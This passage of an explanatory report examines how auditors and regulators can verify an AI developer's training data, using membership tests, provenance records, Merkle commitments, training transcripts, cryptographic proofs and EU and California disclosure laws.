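A newspaper can't plant marks in articles that are already online, so it might start with extraction and then test those articles as a collection. It can easily add random numbers to future articles and keep a dated list. An honest developer can't use any of these tests to prove that it left an article out, because a negative result is weak evidence in every case.

| Test | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports | What the tester needs |
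|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on one article | A suspicion that the model trained on the article or something very similar | Almost nothing | Token probabilities and comparable unseen text or reference models |
| Dataset inference | Use of at least part of a collection, if the unseen text is truly comparable | Little, since the sample may be too small | Token probabilities and many published and unpublished texts |
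| Random canaries or traps | Training on some copy that carried the marks, with a known false positive rate if the tester uses a ranking test | Little, since cleaning may have removed the marks | Token probabilities and a record of marks drawn before publication |
| Data watermark | Training on watermarked text, with a known false positive rate | Little, since the share of marked text may be too small | Model outputs, the secret key and text marked before publication |
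| Extraction of a long, distinctive passage | Training on some copy of that passage | Nothing about whether the model trained on it | Ordinary queries, though token probabilities reveal more |

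## What can a developer's records prove to an auditor?

No test of a finished model can prove that a developer left the newspaper's article out of training, so a developer that did leave it out has to rely on its own records. The auditor, who may work for a regulator, a court or the newspaper, has to decide how far to trust records written by the company under investigation.

### What to write down

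A useful record follows each item from the web to the training run. In the running example, the developer's records might look like this:

| | Newspaper's original | Second site's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The newspaper's page | The second site's page |
| Fetch time | 8 August, 09:14 | 19 August, 22:40 |
| Policy at that time | "train-ai=n", in the server's response | None found in the response or robots.txt |
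| Hash of the page | 7c1e… | b402… |
| Processing steps | Extracted text, matched the copy, deleted | Extracted text, matched the original, kept |
| Dataset version | None | Version 3 |
| Training run | None | Run 12 |

An auditor who reads both columns can see that the developer trained on the text even though its software had found the refusal. The right-hand column alone doesn't reveal this mistake.

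The fetch time matters because the newspaper could change its policy the next day. The software should record "none found" only after checking both places, rather than leave the entry blank, because a blank could also mean that nobody looked. For each processing step, the developer should store the program version and a hash of the result, so that an auditor can rerun the step on the saved page and compare the hashes.

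*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, describes a way to link such records. Every dataset, program and model gets a signed manifest, much like C2PA's. The model's manifest points to the manifests of the data and software that went into it, so an auditor can trace a model back to its sources. Large datasets get one hash per chunk, so several machines can check them in parallel. A public ledger stores the manifests or their hashes.

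Stokes and colleagues designed this to stop attackers from tampering with data. It doesn't stop a developer from signing a false manifest.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. The Olmo 3 developers started with 252.6 billion web documents, and a 500-byte record for each would take up about 126 terabytes. Agreeing on a format for the records may take longer than arranging the storage. NISO (2026), a standards body for publishers and libraries, has announced a 12-month pilot of a minimum set of provenance metadata, but it covers AI systems that retrieve scholarly content, not training.

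### Three claims a developer might make

A developer could use its records to support any of these claims:

- **Inclusion:** it used this item.
- **Exclusion:** it did not use this item.
- **Completeness:** it used nothing outside this list.

The easiest claim for a developer to support is that it trained on a particular item, because it can produce the item, its record and the log of the training run that read it. It might do this to show that it used the scans a hospital had approved.

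To show that an article was excluded from the training data, someone has to search the developer's list of that data for the article and every copy of it, including copies with a new footer or a different address. Finding no match proves exclusion only if the list is complete.

Completeness is the hardest claim to support because it concerns everything the developer did, including things it never wrote down. One counterexample can disprove it, such as a model that reproduces a long passage found nowhere in the list. But an auditor could check every entry and still not know whether the developer used other data. The claim also has to cover data that influenced the model indirectly. If the developer started from another company's model or trained on text that a model had generated, its list is only as complete as the records behind that model.

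An auditor can look for gaps in the developer's list of training data using records kept for other reasons, such as invoices, network logs and the amount of computation the run consumed. These records can reveal a large hidden dataset but not a small one. Suppose the developer lists 5 trillion tokens and the auditor can estimate the true number to within 5%. The developer could then omit 250 billion tokens, or about 250 million news articles of 1,000 tokens each, without the auditor detecting it.

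### Committing to a list and sampling from it

A developer could rewrite its list after a complaint. It can rule this out by publishing a hash of the list before training starts. The hash commits the developer to the list's contents without revealing them.

A Merkle tree makes the commitment easier to check. The developer hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash is left. That last hash, the root, is 32 bytes long, and changing any record would change it. To prove that a record is in the list, the developer reveals the record and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 web data, that means 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

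If the developer sorts the list by address, it can also prove that an address is missing by revealing the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. Someone first has to check that the whole list is in order. This still proves only that the newspaper's address is absent, and the text may be listed under the second site's address.

An auditor can then check the list by sampling. If a share *q* of the records break a policy, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one of them is:

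1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the records break a policy, an auditor who samples 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of finding a violation. If only 0.01% do, the auditor needs about 30,000 samples for the same chance. The size of the list has almost no effect on how many samples the auditor needs.

The auditor should choose the samples at random after the developer has published the root, so that the developer can't tidy up the records in the sample beforehand. The auditor must also compare each record with an independent source, such as the server responses and robots.txt files in a public crawl archive. Otherwise the audit would only show that the developer's records were consistent with each other. At five minutes per record, 3,000 checks would take 250 hours, though software could do much of the checking.

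A regulator can use sampling to check whether a developer generally follows publishers' policies, but a newspaper concerned about its own articles needs someone to search for them. A sample of 3,000 documents from 9.7 billion has about a one in 3.2 million chance of including any particular document. Even if the sample contains no violations, the full set could still contain millions.

A sample of the log cannot include data that the developer left out, however large the sample is. If a team trained on a folder of pirated articles without logging the folder, every check could still pass.

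### Tying the list to the model

Even an accurate list of a dataset's contents doesn't prove that the developer trained a particular model on that dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give the auditor a training transcript containing the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training.

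The auditor can start from one checkpoint, train on the data listed for the next segment, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. It won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences. Retraining the whole run would take too much computation, so the auditor can only check a sample of segments. Suppose a run has 100 segments and the developer used a large amount of unlisted data in ten of them. Retraining five randomly chosen segments would take 5% of the original computation and give a 42% chance of picking at least one of the ten.

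A check that needs less compute uses memorisation. Choi and colleagues found that a model's advantage on its training text over unseen text is usually greatest just after it has trained on that text. If the records list a text as used between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, the model's advantage on it should therefore jump at the seventh.

The auditor can use this to estimate how much of the listed text the developer skipped. Suppose the auditor sets a threshold so that 10% of unseen texts show a jump below it. Among texts the model trained on, perhaps only 1% fall below it. If the developer skipped half of the listed texts, about 5.5% of the whole list would fall below the threshold. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 55%, an upper estimate of the share skipped.

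Developers can also try to forge a whole transcript, for example by choosing starting weights that are already close to the finished model or inventing data that pushes the weights toward it. Choi and colleagues counter this by making the developer set the starting weights and the order of the data in advance, using random numbers that the auditor can check.

Choi and colleagues' methods for checking a developer's list of training data added as little as 1.3% to the computation of a training run. The researchers tested them on small language models, including GPT-2-Small and a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The auditor has to see the data and the weights, and the methods have no mathematical guarantee. The researchers say an efficient check is nearly certain to miss a false list that differs from the true one by only a few items.

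That is a serious limit for the newspaper. The memorisation check finds data that the developer listed but didn't use, so it wouldn't catch a developer who ignored "train-ai=n" and trained on the newspaper's articles without listing them. Retraining a segment might reveal a large hidden collection, but the hardware's random differences would probably hide the effect of one article.

### Cryptographic proofs and attested runs

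A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer could in principle use one to prove that it ran a given training program on the committed list and got exactly these weights, without showing anyone the list or the weights. The proof would rule out unlisted data within that run.

Proofs of training take far too long to produce for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early practical proofs worked mainly for very simple models such as logistic regression. A later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

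Newer systems are faster because they prove less. *zkLLMPoT* proves only how a finished model performs, although its full title includes "proof of training". The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's score on that text without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check a proof in less than half a second.

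The newspaper could use such a proof to learn a secret model's loss on its article, because the developer couldn't give a false number or swap the model after seeing the text. But the proof doesn't involve the training data, so the newspaper would still have to infer from the loss whether the article was used in training, and these membership inference tests are weak for single articles.

*ZKPROV* (2025) describes proofs that bind a model to datasets with signed metadata, without proving every training step. Such a proof could give a hospital evidence that a developer used approved scans, but it wouldn't prove that the developer used nothing else.

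Training inside a trusted execution environment currently gives an auditor better evidence that the records list all the training data. The processor can attest to which program ran, and the program can output the root of the dataset's Merkle tree and the hash of the finished weights. If the auditor has confirmed that the program starts from random weights and reads only the dataset committed to by that root, the signed report covers all the data used in the run.

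| Method | Models tested | Cost | Cheating it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcript | GPT-2-Small and Pythia, including 1 billion parameters | From 1.3% extra computation | A few unlisted items |
| Proof of every training step | VGG-11 | 15 minutes per step | Training on other data before or after the proved run |
| Proof of a finished model's score | Up to 13 billion parameters | About two minutes for the main operations | Any lie about the training data |
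| Attested run | Up to about 43 billion parameters, on one machine | 11–24% slower | Physical attacks on the hardware, and later training elsewhere |

The figures for attested runs come from the speed tests of protected GPUs described earlier, which didn't include any audit of training data. An auditor would also have to compare the hash of the attested weights with the hash of the model the company offers. Customers of a hosted chatbot can't make that comparison themselves.

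Every method in the table would also accept a list that describes its contents misleadingly. If the developer had another model rewrite the newspaper's article before the run, the developer could truthfully list the rewritten text as "synthetic data". To catch this, the auditor needs the records of the steps before training.

### Searching an open corpus

Auditors can check much more when a developer publishes the training data. OLMoTrace, a tool for the Allen Institute's OLMo models, finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average time of 4.5 seconds for this kind of search.

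A word-for-word search can miss copied code when a model changes a few names, as it often does when adapting code to a user's program. Gurioli and colleagues therefore search in two stages. A small model with 300 million parameters first finds the 100 files in the collection most similar to the generated code. Winnowing, an older method for detecting plagiarism, then ranks those files by how many hashes of short character sequences they share with that code. The user gets a list of likely sources, which can include each source's author and licence.

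The team tested the two-stage method on files from The Stack v2, a public collection of code. They took fragments from the files, replaced some of the names, and searched for the sources among 100,000 files. The method did about as well as Winnowing alone on fragments of 30 tokens and better on fragments of 60 tokens or more, by up to 5.4%. Its search time also grows much more slowly as the collection gets larger. However, a full training set can contain billions of files, far more than the test used, and the altered fragments were imitations of what a model might write, not actual model output.

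A match doesn't prove that the model copied that file. Gurioli and colleagues say their system finds possible sources and does not measure memorisation. But a user who finds a close match under a share-alike licence at least knows whose terms to check.

Searching the corpus is more useful to a publisher than tracing a model's answers to their sources, because the search can find articles that the model never recites. A company could offer this search while keeping its data secret. The publisher would submit its articles, and an independent body would search the company's corpus and report any matches. An auditor could test the service by submitting texts known to be in the corpus and checking whether the search finds them.

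### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, published a template for the summary in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page template with sections on the developer and model, the data sources, and the handling of opt-outs and illegal content. The sources include public and private datasets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data.

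For scraped pages, developers using the template list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken from them, and small companies list fewer. A large newspaper's domain may appear on the list, but a freelancer's small website probably won't, even if the developer used every page of it.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and graded each against up to 242 criteria:

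| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Microsoft had not labelled the document as its legal summary, so the grade may be harsh. The grades measure how well a developer filled in the template, not whether the answers were true.

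The AI Office couldn't enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict market access, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Blankvoort and colleagues had worried that training summaries would get less attention than other duties. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

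California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law doesn't define that phrase, as Conventus Law points out. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

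xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block the law. It called AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. xAI also argues that the law compels speech in breach of the US Constitution. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty still applies.

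### What the summaries leave out

Popular AI looked at what OpenAI and xAI had published under the California law. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems by broad source, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and says it began collecting around 2018. xAI also lists broad groups. Neither description would help the newspaper find out whether a company had used its article.

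| Question | EU summary | California summary | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kinds of source did the developer use? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it scrape this website? | Only for the largest sources | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Did it use this article? | No | No | Yes, if the record is complete |
| What policy did the crawler find? | Only the developer's general approach to opt-outs | No | Yes |
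| Which training run used the article? | No | No | Yes |

Research papers often reveal even less. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) compared music generation systems in tables with 105 rows in total. For 43 of them, the only entry for training data was a code meaning "undisclosed, in-house or web-collected". Another 20 rows had a code for licensed or Creative Commons data, and 11 described methods that add no training data. Nearly all the rest named a public or synthetic dataset. A technical report on Qwen-Music put its training data at more than five million hours but did not explain where the recordings came from.

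Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that undisclosed data isn't necessarily unlawful, and that a "licensed" label doesn't show that anyone checked every right in a recording. EU lawmakers required developers to publish training summaries to help people assert their rights, but an audit has to start from the item-level records behind those summaries.

Modrzejewski and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and others that combined records with tests of the output. The researchers logged every recording that users supplied to a music generator. To find material that had come from the model itself, they then searched the generated music for copies of training tracks missing from that log, and found few.

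### Who should see the records?

Developers have good reasons not to publish their full records, but those reasons are much weaker against letting an auditor inspect the records in confidence. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. The records and the text behind them may also contain personal information, including users' conversations.

The auditor can search the data on a locked-down computer that the developer provides, and leave with only the results. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case, OpenAI let the newspaper's side search training data on machines that OpenAI provided. The auditor must still be able to run its own programs and confirm that the data matches the published root. Otherwise the developer could prepare a clean copy for the inspection.

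A regulator can demand records without waiting for a lawsuit. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office on where their training data came from and how they filtered it. But the office supervises many companies and doesn't decide whether a developer owes money to a particular newspaper.

A court can rule on a developer's use of data, and it can order the developer to hand over emails and its staff to answer questions. The book authors who won a settlement from Anthropic used their lawsuit to learn which pirate libraries the company had downloaded. But a newspaper may need some evidence that its articles were used before a case gets that far, and the developer holds most of that evidence. A lawsuit also costs more than a single article is worth.

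An appointed auditor could check many publishers' complaints at once and spread the cost across them. But an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead appoint the auditor and charge the developer.

A sensible division would give the public the summary and the root of the list, publishers a search for their own articles, and the auditor the records and samples of the text. Regulators and courts could demand the rest when they had grounds for suspicion.

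The best source on whether the records are complete may be a person, such as an engineer who helped load a folder of articles that was never recorded. An auditor could not discover that folder by sampling the log. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, along with a complaint tool and a way for companies that build on a model to report its developer.
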